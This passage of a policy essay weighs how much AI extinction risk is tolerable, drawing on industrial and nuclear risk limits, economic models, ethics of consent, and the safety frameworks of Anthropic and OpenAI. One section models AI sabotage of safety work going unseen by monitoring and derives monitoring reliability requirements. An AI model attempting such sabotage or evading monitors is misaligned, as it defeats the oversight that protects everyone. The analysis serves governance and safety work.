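This extension is doubtful, mainly because it applies the rule to an event with 164 million times as many deaths. HSE says the original criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. HSE also said it did not enforce risk reductions on societal grounds alone, so companies did not have to meet the extended limits as they did the individual ones.

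Lowering the permitted probability in strict proportion to the number of deaths is also a choice. If it fell with the square of the number of deaths instead, the limit for extinction would be about one in 10^20. According to the guidance, researchers had questioned this kind of extra aversion to large accidents. But they were studying accidents at industrial sites, which leave the rest of society intact, and the case for extra aversion is much stronger when nobody would survive.

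No developer could show that it had met a limit of one in a trillion, because the chance of a mistake in its safety argument would be far larger. Natural dangers alone could carry an extinction risk of up to 1 in 870,000 a year, about a million times the limit, and people do not treat that as an emergency. The calculation still shows how much depends on the type of limit. On its own, the British limit on individual risk would allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction a year, about 82 million times the extended limit for societal risk.

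### Russell's limit for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, has proposed a limit between these extremes. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he takes one in 10 million a year as an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, and reasons that the limit for extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), he asks AI companies to prove they can reduce the yearly risk of losing control to one in 100 million, “in line with nuclear reactor requirements”.

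Actual reactor requirements are much looser than that. The American benchmark for serious damage to a reactor's core is one in 10,000 a year, and one in 10 million is closer to what designers expect of the best new reactors. If Russell had started from the American benchmark and again made the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times stricter, he would have arrived at between one in 100,000 and one in a million a year.

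His second step errs in the other direction. A limit only 10 to 100 times stricter than the one for a meltdown seems lenient, because a meltdown may kill nobody, and extinction would kill 820,000 times as many people as a meltdown that eventually killed 10,000.

The NRC's method might give Russell better support for his range. If AI could add no more than 0.1% to the extinction risk from natural dangers, its limit would be at most about one in 870 million a year. If the background risk also included war and engineered pandemics, and came to 0.1% a year, the limit would be one in a million a year, about 1,000 times as high. The method therefore supports Russell's figures only for someone who thinks AI's risk should be small compared with natural risks alone, rather than with natural and human-made risks together.

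Russell also said that existing AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a risk of about 0.1% a year. The article compares this with company leaders' estimates of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe. If those estimates referred to extinction within a decade, the risk would be between one million and 28 million times Russell's limit.

The table treats each figure as a yearly chance of extinction, with 8.2 billion people alive.

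| Figure | Chance per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's estimate, spread over ten years | More than 1 in 100 | More than 82 million |
| British limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 | 8.2 million |
| British limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 |
| British "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in a million | 8,200 |
| US goal for prompt deaths near a reactor | About 1 in 2 million | About 4,100 |
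| Russell's limit | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | 82 to 8 |
| British 50-death criterion, extended | About 1 in 820 billion | 0.01 |

Russell has also urged governments to set a separate acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, NDTV reports. He has given the same limit, one in 100 million, for both extinction and loss of control. The limit for loss of control should arguably be looser, because people might survive it.

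### What avoiding a risk is worth

The second check puts the risk in dollars. If a statistical life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, points out that this is more than a year's output per person, about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, the $100,000 would be roughly 5% of output a year.

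The same arithmetic can test a stated risk tolerance. Suppose someone accepts a 1% risk of extinction for cheaper software and other conveniences worth $1,000 a person in total. If a life is valued at $10 million, $1,000 compensates a person for only a 0.01% risk of death. The benefits would have to be worth 100 times as much to justify a 1% risk, even if extinction were no worse than the same number of separate deaths.

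Jones's second benchmark is Covid-19. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP, mostly by cutting back on economic activity, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that high. Jones acknowledges that the comparison is suggestive but loose, because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. The 0.3% also died despite the precautions, so we cannot tell from these figures how many deaths the lost output prevented.

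How much to spend also depends on how much safety the money would buy. Jones's model therefore asks what share of its income a society should give up each year until the danger arrives. In the main case:

1. AI carries a one-time extinction risk of 1%, which arrives in ten years.
2. Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
3. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
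4. An average American's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption.
5. Future generations count for nothing.

The best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best spending level falls to 8.3% if the starting risk is 0.5%, or to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk can be removed. It rises to 29.5% if future people count for as much as a population the size of today's.

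Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with random ones. The starting risk varied evenly between 0 and 2%, the share of it that could be removed between 0 and 100%, the effect of spending a year's GDP between 0 and 99%, the value of a life between $5 million and $15 million, and the time until the danger between 5 and 20 years. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

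The zeros arise because spending is worthwhile only if the first dollar buys enough safety. With the main case's other inputs, a starting risk of 0.1% is too low to justify any spending. When Jones let the starting risk be as high as 10%, average spending rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of zeros fell to 13%.

These results support spending a lot on safety more strongly than they support spending 8% of GDP. The 8.1% is an average over ranges that Jones chose, and the inputs for how well spending reduces risk are guesses. In his July 2025 slides, he lists the evidence on this as an open question. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion, according to Gilson (2026), so 8.1% would be about $2.5 trillion a year. There are nowhere near enough safety researchers to use that much money. In his February 2026 slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones calls spending $100 billion,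 a third of 1% of GDP, "easy to justify".

Society can pay for safety by forgoing output as well as by funding it directly. Most of the 4% that Americans gave up during the pandemic was output they never produced. A company also forgoes output when it delays a profitable model for six months of testing, and such delays on a large scale could cost society several per cent of GDP even if no extra researchers were hired.

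### Why the same methods support a gamble

In Jones's earlier model, a planner would accept a 29% risk of extinction for an AI that raised growth to 10% a year and halved the death rate. The same methods also justify spending trillions to remove a fraction of a percentage point of extinction risk. Both results follow from valuing years of life highly compared with money.

In the earlier model, the alternative is never having AI, so people who value extra years of life highly will risk a lot of the years they already have. The later model assumes that AI is coming anyway, so people who spend on safety give up only money, not the medical benefits.

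A single planner can hold both positions. With γ = 2, the earlier model gives a score of 458 for surviving with AI and longer lives, and 325 for never building it. At a 10% risk, launching scores about 412, so the planner goes ahead. But cutting the risk from 10% to 9.9% would add 0.46 points, which is worth nearly half a year of today's consumption, or about $18,000 a person. The planner would therefore pay $10,000 a person for that cut, but would still launch if the cut were unavailable.

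The heart patient in Bostrom's analogy, who will soon die without an operation, might likewise accept a 29% chance of dying in surgery and still sell a house to pay for a surgeon whose patients die 28% of the time.

A high break-even risk therefore doesn't justify neglecting safety. A developer who cites the 29% to defend a launch but spends little to lower the risk ignores the part of Jones's reasoning that supports such spending.

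### Whether the benefits of AI change the comparison

Axios wrote that almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten risk of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. This is true of planes and reactors, but someone with an otherwise untreatable cancer might take a drug with a one-in-ten chance of killing them. Bostrom compares everyone to a patient in a similar position.

HSE accepts part of this argument. It notes that electricity kills about one person in a million each year but saves many more through heating, lighting and life-support machines. It also puts the ordinary risk of death at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime. An AI that halved this would lower everyone's yearly risk by 1 in 200, which is 50 times the limit of 1 in 10,000 that HSE sets on risks imposed on the public. Someone who cared only about their own chance of dying could reasonably think it perverse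 to refuse such an AI because it broke that limit.

But HSE deliberately makes its upper limit independent of benefits, because it holds that everyone has a right to some level of protection, and a rule that only adds up benefits and costs doesn't limit what anyone may do to a particular person. HSE does make exceptions, such as letting emergency services take otherwise intolerable risks for a short time to save lives. A developer might argue that 170,000 deaths a day are also an emergency, but firefighters choose their work and mostly endanger themselves, whereas a launch would endanger everybody.

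The benefits of electricity are also well established, as are those of an approved drug, because its maker had to test it on patients. Nobody has comparable evidence that superintelligence would halve mortality, or that slower and safer AI could not provide many of the same medical benefits. A regulator who counted the promised benefits would have to discount them for both reasons.

The requirement to keep reducing a risk is harder to apply to AI than to a chemical plant. HSE can tell a company to spend up to ten times what a safety measure is worth because the company loses only money. If delaying AI causes deaths from disease, the same rule would allow up to ten of those deaths to prevent one expected death from AI.

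## Deciding who may accept the risk for everyone

We can use a break-even risk to judge when a gamble is good on average, but not to decide who may take it on behalf of 8.2 billion people, hardly any of whom have had a say.

### Roulette and surgery

At a summit on AI in New Delhi in February 2026, Stuart Russell accused governments of a dereliction of duty for letting private companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). Russell believes that the CEO of every leading AI company would like to disarm, but that if one did so alone, competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove the CEO.

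In a 2023 essay, Yampolskiy and the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt also used the comparison to Russian roulette, but with a live round in almost every chamber. They argue that nobody could control a self-improving AI even in principle, because people would have to predict and check the decisions of something far more intelligent than themselves. The usual game has one round in six chambers, a risk of about 17%. A 5% risk of extinction is equivalent to one round in 20 chambers.

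Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a heart patient's risky surgery rather than to Russian roulette, and he is right that roulette leaves out both the benefits of superintelligence and the deaths that would continue without it. But his patient has only months to live, while the average person has about 40 years left. A closer match would be a healthy 35-year-old who has a condition that will be fatal at 75 and whose surgeons get better every year. That patient would have good reason to delay the operation.

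A surgical patient also consents to the risk. A surgeon who drugged someone and operated on them would commit a serious crime, even if the operation was likely to succeed and did. Doctors may operate on an unconscious stranger in an emergency, but only because they can't ask in time. Most people can be asked about the risk from advanced AI, and there is time to ask them.

Roulette is the better comparison in this respect, because Russell objects that companies are pointing the gun at other people. But both comparisons leave out the hardest part of the problem. One heart patient can refuse surgery while another accepts it. With superintelligence, refusing the risk also denies the cure to people who want it, and accepting the risk imposes it on everyone else.

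### Adding up the benefits

*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) describes the standard answer in risk analysis, which is that people may impose a risk if its total benefits outweigh its total harms, each weighted by probability. In Jones's model with γ = 2, a 5% risk of extinction narrowly fails this test if AI only speeds up growth, because the limit is then 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 29% and a 5% risk passes.

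Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, has two objections to this method. The first is that expected values are a reliable guide only when people make many similar decisions. A region that expects 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 with optional ones has so many accidents that making belts compulsory will almost certainly save lives. But a 0.1% chance of killing 50 people could turn out far worse than a 10% chance of killing one, even though it has half as many expected deaths. Over many such choices, good and bad luck would roughly cancel out. Hansson points out that this can't happen with a nuclear war or another threat to all human life.

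This removes one reason for relying on expected values, but people facing a unique choice still need some way to weigh the odds. The heart patient will probably have the operation only once, but it would still be strange to ignore the surgeon's success rate.

Hansson also objects that adding up benefits ignores who receives them. He imagines a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a 0.1% risk of death each. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10, but Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse because it would be unfair to the repairman. Launching superintelligence would expose everyone to the same 5% risk, which might seem fairer, but the benefits could still be very unequal, and the total would not show this.

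### What each person could reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed a different approach, called contractualism, in which an action is right only if people could justify it to everyone it affects. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains that contractualists compare individual people's complaints against each option, without adding them together, and choose the option that faces the weakest such complaint when only the strongest one against each is counted. They would save one person from a fatal illness rather than spare any number of others a mild headache.

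Risk makes this harder to apply. The philosopher Johann Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 would probably die. A contractualist who looks at the outcome rejects the second vaccine, because some child will almost certainly die, and death is much worse than a paralysed leg. Frick looks at each child's prospects beforehand and prefers the second vaccine, because a 0.1% risk of death is a smaller burden than the certainty of a paralysed leg. Scanlon took the first approach but later changed his position, crediting Frick.

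The extinction case differs from the vaccine case because everyone lives or dies together. If the launch carries a 5% risk, there is a 95% chance that it kills nobody and a 5% chance that it kills everybody, so nobody can object that someone is almost certain to die. A contractualist could still count each possible death as if it were certain, but would then have to forbid many ordinary activities too. It seems more sensible to discount each person's complaint by the probability of their death, as Frick does.

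Frick's method can then support an early launch. Suppose a launch today would carry a 5% risk, but waiting 13 years would cut it to 1.3%, because research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. With typical death rates for a rich country, the chances of living to see a successful launch are roughly:

| Age today | Launch now | Wait 13 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 97% |
| 80 | 95% | 24% |

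If a successful launch of advanced AI would give both an 80-year-old and a 20-year-old very long lives, the 80-year-old loses far more from waiting than the 20-year-old loses from a launch now. Billions of young people would each have a small complaint, but contractualists can't add those complaints together. The 80-year-old's complaint is the strongest, so under contractualism the launch should go ahead.

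Many people would resist this conclusion because they think killing someone is worse than letting them die of old age. Frick's vaccine example doesn't test that belief, since the virus causes every death. A contractualist who gave enough extra weight to deaths caused by the launch would favour waiting. People could also complain of losing more than years of life, such as everything they hoped to leave behind.

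Rüger objects that Frick's method depends too much on what people happen not to know. He imagines a villain holding 26 hostages in glass boxes, one weaker than the rest. The villain will either shoot at the weak box and kill the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, leaving their occupants with scars that reduce their quality of life from 10 to 9.5. If we know that Zeta is in the weak box, her complaint is the strongest and we should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the weak one. Shooting at it then gives every hostage an expected quality of life of about 9.62, compared with 9.52 for the alternative. Under Frick's method, we should now let the villain kill whoever is inside, but Rüger sees no reason why hiding the hostages' identities should change what is right.

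A developer could exploit the same weakness by leaving it unclear who will benefit. In the earlier case, only a tenth of humanity gets the 1,400-year lives. If nobody knew who would be chosen, a launch with a 5% risk would give everyone an expected 167 years. Once people knew, nine-tenths of them would see that the launch cut their own life expectancy from 40 years to 38, and the developer could no longer tell them that it was in their interest.

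Societies often justify risky activities partly by promising to compensate the victims. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that views like Frick's can't explain why victims should receive a reasonable amount. Extinction makes the problem worse because it leaves nobody to pay or receive compensation, so any payment would have to come before the launch. At the American value of $10 million for a statistical life, compensating people for a 5% risk would cost $500,000 each, or about $4 quadrillion worldwide, which is more than 30 years of the world's economic output. Using lower values for poorer countries would reduce the total, but people there would be paid less for running the same risk.

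### Why a ban on imposed risk would forbid driving

Hansson explains why a simpler rule, that nobody may put other people's lives at risk without their consent, would fail. Anyone in a town could stop everyone else from driving, or stop a neighbour from burning coal. The result would be what he calls "a society of stalemates", in which people block each other.

The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that traditional theories of rights provide no natural place to set a limit below which risks are allowed. Under these theories, stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so there is no minimum harm, and there is no better way to choose a minimum probability. Someone who says that a 5% risk of extinction violates people's rights therefore needs something other than these theories to explain why a one-in-a-million risk would not.

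Road accidents cause about 1.2 million deaths a year, roughly 2% of all deaths, so a 5% risk of extinction is only two or three times as likely to kill a given person as a lifetime of traffic. The more important differences between driving and superintelligence are that road deaths leave survivors and that people impose the danger of traffic on each other and accept it in return.

Hansson builds his own rule on this kind of exchange. He starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to have others put them at risk, then asks what could override it. He rejects two simple answers:

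- **A greater benefit to somebody** is too permissive, because it lets one person pay for another's gain.
- **A greater benefit to the person at risk** is too strict if it applies to each activity separately. A stranger's car journey is no use to me, so I could forbid it.

People can instead benefit from a whole system of risks. You might live near a factory whose products you never use, while people elsewhere live near one that makes things you need. But a system can benefit everyone and still be unjust. Hansson imagines a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be outside society, while another class lives in comfort and safety. His preliminary proposal is therefore that people may impose a risk on someone only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

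The race to build superintelligence doesn't meet this standard. A few companies would impose a 5% risk on everybody, most of whom have no guarantee of getting the medicine or a share of the wealth. Developers could come closer to meeting it by making binding commitments to share both and by giving the public a real say in whether to launch.

Even then, Hansson's rule doesn't specify what to compare the launch with. If Bostrom is right about the medicine, a launch at 5% risk would greatly raise a 20-year-old's life expectancy compared with never building superintelligence, but it would slightly lower their chance of getting that medicine compared with waiting 13 years. The rule is most useful for identifying what is unfair about a proposed launch, and it doesn't determine whether the limit should be 5% or 0.5%.

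Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, suggests sorting people by whether they face the risk, benefit from it or make the decision, then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. The head of an AI company has all three roles. Most other people face the risk and may benefit, but don't make the decision. Unlike a factory owner who lives far from the pollution, AI developers would die too if a launch caused human extinction. Sharing the risk gives them a reason to be careful, but it doesn't entitle them to decide for everyone.

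### Who gains from an early launch

Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. Old and sick people may not live to see a later one. People with a poor quality of life have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds.

The interests of rich and poor people conflict in a similar way, because extra consumption matters more to the poor. Jones's second model, with γ = 2 and no medical gains, gives these break-even risks for growth of 10% instead of 2%:

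| Yearly consumption | Break-even risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 21% |
| $20,000 | 10% |
| $40,000 (American average) | 4.9% |
| $80,000 | 2.4% |

Based on their own interests, someone living on $20,000 a year should favour the launch at a 5% risk and someone living on $80,000 should oppose it, even if they agree about everything else. But the table assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If most of the gains went to people who own shares in AI companies, poor people would face the same risk for a much smaller benefit.

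Poor people also tend to die sooner. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. Because poor countries have younger populations, the gap in average remaining life is much smaller, but Bostrom says it doesn't disappear.

Many philosophers think that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that giving the worse off this priority strengthens the case for an early launch. As a rough illustration, suppose half the population is old and has a 5% chance of dying each year, and the other half is young and has a 0.2% chance. If research removes 10% of the AI risk a year, the best time to launch under the simplified timing rule is when the risk falls to about 20%. If the old people's interests count double, this threshold rises to about 24%. The effect is modest because waiting still makes the launch safer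 for everyone.

Old people have the fewest years left, but they may not be the worst off, because they have already had long lives. Bostrom doubts that years already lived should count against them. He imagines a single dose of a treatment and two people, aged 10 and 20, who would each die at 30 without it and live to 50 with it. He thinks the 10-year-old has no stronger claim to the dose, because both would otherwise have equally short lives. If we judge people by their total lifespan, he expects that giving priority to the worst off would still favour an earlier launch in rich countries, where today's children will probably live longer than people who are now about 80. He is less sure about poor countries, where many infants die.

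But Bostrom measures how well off people would be without superintelligence. A failed launch would create a new group of worst-off people. A five-year-old killed by the launch would have had a far shorter life than an 80-year-old who died waiting for superintelligence. Someone who gives priority to whoever ends up with the least should therefore be especially anxious to avoid a failed launch, so concern for the worst off can support caution at least as well as speed.

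We also can't infer what people want from their interests. Bostrom notes that people may care about younger or older relatives as well as themselves, and that they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

### What the public says

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and public figures as different as Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

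Under the second condition, the ban would remain until the public supported building superintelligence, even if every expert agreed that it was safe. That makes sense to anyone who thinks companies need permission to transform other people's lives as well as to endanger them. But the *Statement* doesn't say how much support is enough, whose support counts or what level of risk is safe.

The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults from around the same time. In it, 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until they could prove it safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute wants a ban, so it had an interest in the result. The 64% also combines people who might eventually welcome superhuman AI if it were proven safe with people who never want it built.

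In a Gallup survey of about 3,000 American adults in spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. This is good evidence that Americans will accept somewhat slower development for safety, but some of the 80% may have been thinking about their personal data and not about extinction.

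Neither poll asked people what probability of extinction they would accept. People who demand proof of safety may not mean a limit of zero, even though that is the literal meaning, since they also expect drug companies to prove that medicines are safe and still take medicines with rare fatal side effects. A poll could ask respondents to choose between a launch now at 5% risk and a launch in 13 years at 1.3%, then vary the numbers. It should test several wordings, since even AI researchers gave different estimates of the risk when the question changed.

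### Whether a vote could make the risk legitimate

Suppose the world held a referendum to get the majority consent Haggstrom wants, and 60% of adults voted to accept a 5% risk of extinction. The vote would give a launch much more legitimacy than the approval of a company's board. Democracies already put dissenters' lives at risk when they set speed limits, build nuclear plants and go to war.

Losing voters, however, can usually campaign to reverse a decision, and courts may protect their basic rights. Nobody could reverse a launch that killed everyone, which is a good reason to require much more than a bare majority. Requiring unanimity, though, would give every person on Earth a veto and recreate Hansson's stalemate.

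About 2.4 billion people are under 18 and could not vote. Parents can consent to surgery for a child, but they are supposed to decide in the child's interest. They may not agree to a dangerous operation on a healthy child to help a grandparent. Most children could wait for a safer launch, so adults who voted for an early one to save themselves would be risking their children's lives. But parents who thought delay would put their children in even greater danger could vote for an early launch in good faith.

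A national vote would leave out most of the people at risk. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so a bare majority there would represent roughly 2% of those at risk. Americans can accept a danger for themselves, but they have no authority to accept it for Indians or Nigerians. An agreement among governments would cover more people, though many governments don't represent their citizens well.

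People who want an early launch could reply that a ban also lacks consent. Nobody has asked the 80-year-old in the earlier example whether they would trade a 95% chance of a much longer life for a 24% chance. This objection is serious, and consent alone can't settle the question because some people will reject whichever choice is made. Even so, one reason to treat the choices differently is that if a vote to wait is a mistake, the survivors can vote again, while a failed launch would leave no survivors.

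The result could also depend on who wrote the ballot. A voter might accept a 5% risk if the alternative was never having superintelligence, but reject it if the alternative was a safer launch in 13 years. A company that wanted to launch soon would have an incentive to leave the safer launch off the ballot.

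## Writing a limit into company policy and law

A 1% limit on the risk of extinction could not stop a launch, even if the whole world voted for it, until someone turned it into a rule that specifies what a company must measure and what it must do if the result is too high. AI companies and legislatures have written many rules since 2023, but these mostly concern what a model can do rather than how likely it is to kill people.

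### Limits on risk and limits on capability

A risk limit is a maximum probability of some harm. It might forbid a company to raise the chance of a terrorist acquiring a biological weapon by more than 0.01 percentage points. A capability limit is instead based on an ability, such as guiding a science graduate through making such a weapon. Once a model has that ability, the company must add safeguards or stop.

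Capability limits are easier to apply, because a company can test what its model can do. But the danger also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how well society has prepared. So a company with separate capability limits for biology and hacking may unintentionally accept far more risk from one than from the other.

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a regulator or company should first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then trace the routes from a model's capabilities to harm and work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level without better safeguards. Developers would make most decisions by testing for those capabilities. In 2024 they found that companies setting capability limits mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so.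 Ignoring likelihood can make a limit too strict or too loose.

Until risk estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues want them to inform decisions but not determine them. This is sensible given how poor the estimates are, but a company could ignore an estimate and still say it had informed the decision. They also suggest a firmer option of requiring a company that exceeds the risk limit to notify a regulator, who could veto the project.

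### From a yearly limit to a rule for one model

Suppose a government allows AI to cause at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction a year, the same as Britain's limit for risks imposed on the public. It could divide this budget as follows:

1. Five companies build the most advanced models, so each gets a fifth of the budget, or 1 in 50,000.
2. Each company reserves half of its share for people misusing its models and half for models escaping control. That leaves 1 in 100,000 for loss of control.
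3. Each company trains four such models a year, so each model gets 1 in 400,000.

Now take a model that is capable of sabotaging its developer's safety work. For this to end in extinction, the model has to attempt sabotage, the company's monitoring has to miss it, and the missed sabotage has to lead to everyone's death. Suppose experts put the chance of an attempt at 1%, and the chance that a missed attempt leads to extinction at 5%. If m is the chance that monitoring misses an attempt, the company needs

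0.01 × m × 0.05 ≤ 1/400,000

so m can be at most 0.5%. The rule for the company is then that it may run a model capable of this sabotage only if its monitoring catches at least 99.5% of attempts. It could test this by staging attempts. If monitoring caught 600 in a row, the company could be about 95% confident of meeting the standard, provided that real sabotage is no harder to spot than the staged kind.

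The 1% and 5% are invented, and nobody can measure the real figures well. If the chance of an attempt were 10%, monitoring would have to catch 99.95% of attempts. The original limit affects this requirement even more. Under Stuart Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year, monitoring could miss only one attempt in 2 million. No realistic test could show that monitoring was that reliable, so the rule would in effect ban any model capable of the sabotage.

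Someone must also decide how to divide the risk budget. American rules for rocket launches once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, which Koessler and colleagues note is about the same in total. Dividing an AI risk budget equally among companies has a weakness, because each company's share shrinks when others enter the race. If the number of companies grew from five to ten, each of the original five would have to halve its risk to keep the total within the limit.

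### What the companies have written

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks “would be deemed intolerable”, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A UK government press release lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI among them. The 16 companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, the law firm Freshfields reports.

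The Seoul text let companies define the thresholds by capability, so they could comply without setting a limit on risk. METR later counted 12 published company policies and listed capability thresholds among their common elements.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July contains no numerical probability of extinction. To keep catastrophic risks "reliably low", Anthropic recommends, among other things, that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic also promises to publish a report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Its chief executive and one other officer make that judgement. If their case depends heavily on the danger that competitors' models pose anyway,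 the board and an oversight trust must also approve it.

The other two companies also use words instead of a number. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires a dangerous model's risks to be “sufficiently minimized” before the company goes ahead with it. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a process that includes “explicit determinations of risk acceptability”. An engineer who would accept a 1% risk and one who would accept 0.001% could both agree to any of these phrases, so readers can't infer a company's risk tolerance from them.

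### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was closer to a hard limit. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying that the policy implicitly required it to “temporarily pause training of more powerful models” if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026, arguing that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense “if competitors are blazing ahead”, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

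Anthropic now promises to delay development only in two situations, both involving models that pass its threshold for automated AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained before going ahead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then match their precautions before going ahead.

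Neither promise applies to a close race against a careless rival, the situation that worries many people most. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either promise applies. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but that freedom does not commit it to a limit.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. That is a fair defence against the charge of bad faith, but it also means the old commitment was weaker than it looked. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders consider the change a broken promise, and that some now think no company's safety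 commitments are worth anything.

### Anthropic meets its threshold for faster research

The threshold for automated AI research concerns AI that speeds up its own development. Anthropic would meet it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company were to “observe or expect” a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation and likely to lead to even greater acceleration. If some measure of capabilities normally improved ninefold in a year, a doubling of the pace would mean an 81-fold improvement, or two years' progress in one.

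On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met this threshold “based on what we expect from future models” and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that a day earlier the company had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet it. The statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. Acting on expectations makes sense here because by the time test results show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. But Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check the decision.

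Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Under the 2023 approach, reaching a threshold without adequate safeguards would have meant a pause. Now, once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, pursue ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish the results for outside review. Anthropic said it was still “evaluating the implications”. Amodei announced on 30 November that training of the next model would be delayed, but the policy leaves such delays to the company's discretion except in the two situations described above.

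### A threshold that slowed OpenAI

OpenAI's framework had a stricter clause. If a model reached the “Critical” level of danger, OpenAI would “halt further development” until it had specified adequate safeguards, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). For hacking, a model reaches that level if it can independently find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems.

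On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra had critical cyber capabilities. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on the latest models OpenAI meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold for critical cyber capabilities, and *Path to Astra* describes the stronger safeguards it was preparing for the release.

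This is good evidence that a written limit can slow a project, and that the limit does not have to be a probability. It is weaker evidence that the limit caused this slowdown, because OpenAI also had to respond to the July breach at Hugging Face. The interruption was short, and OpenAI was training a more powerful model by 28 August.

### What the law requires

A legal limit should bind a company more firmly than its own policy, which it can rewrite. The Centre for the Governance of AI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Lawmakers have mostly left companies to set their own limits.

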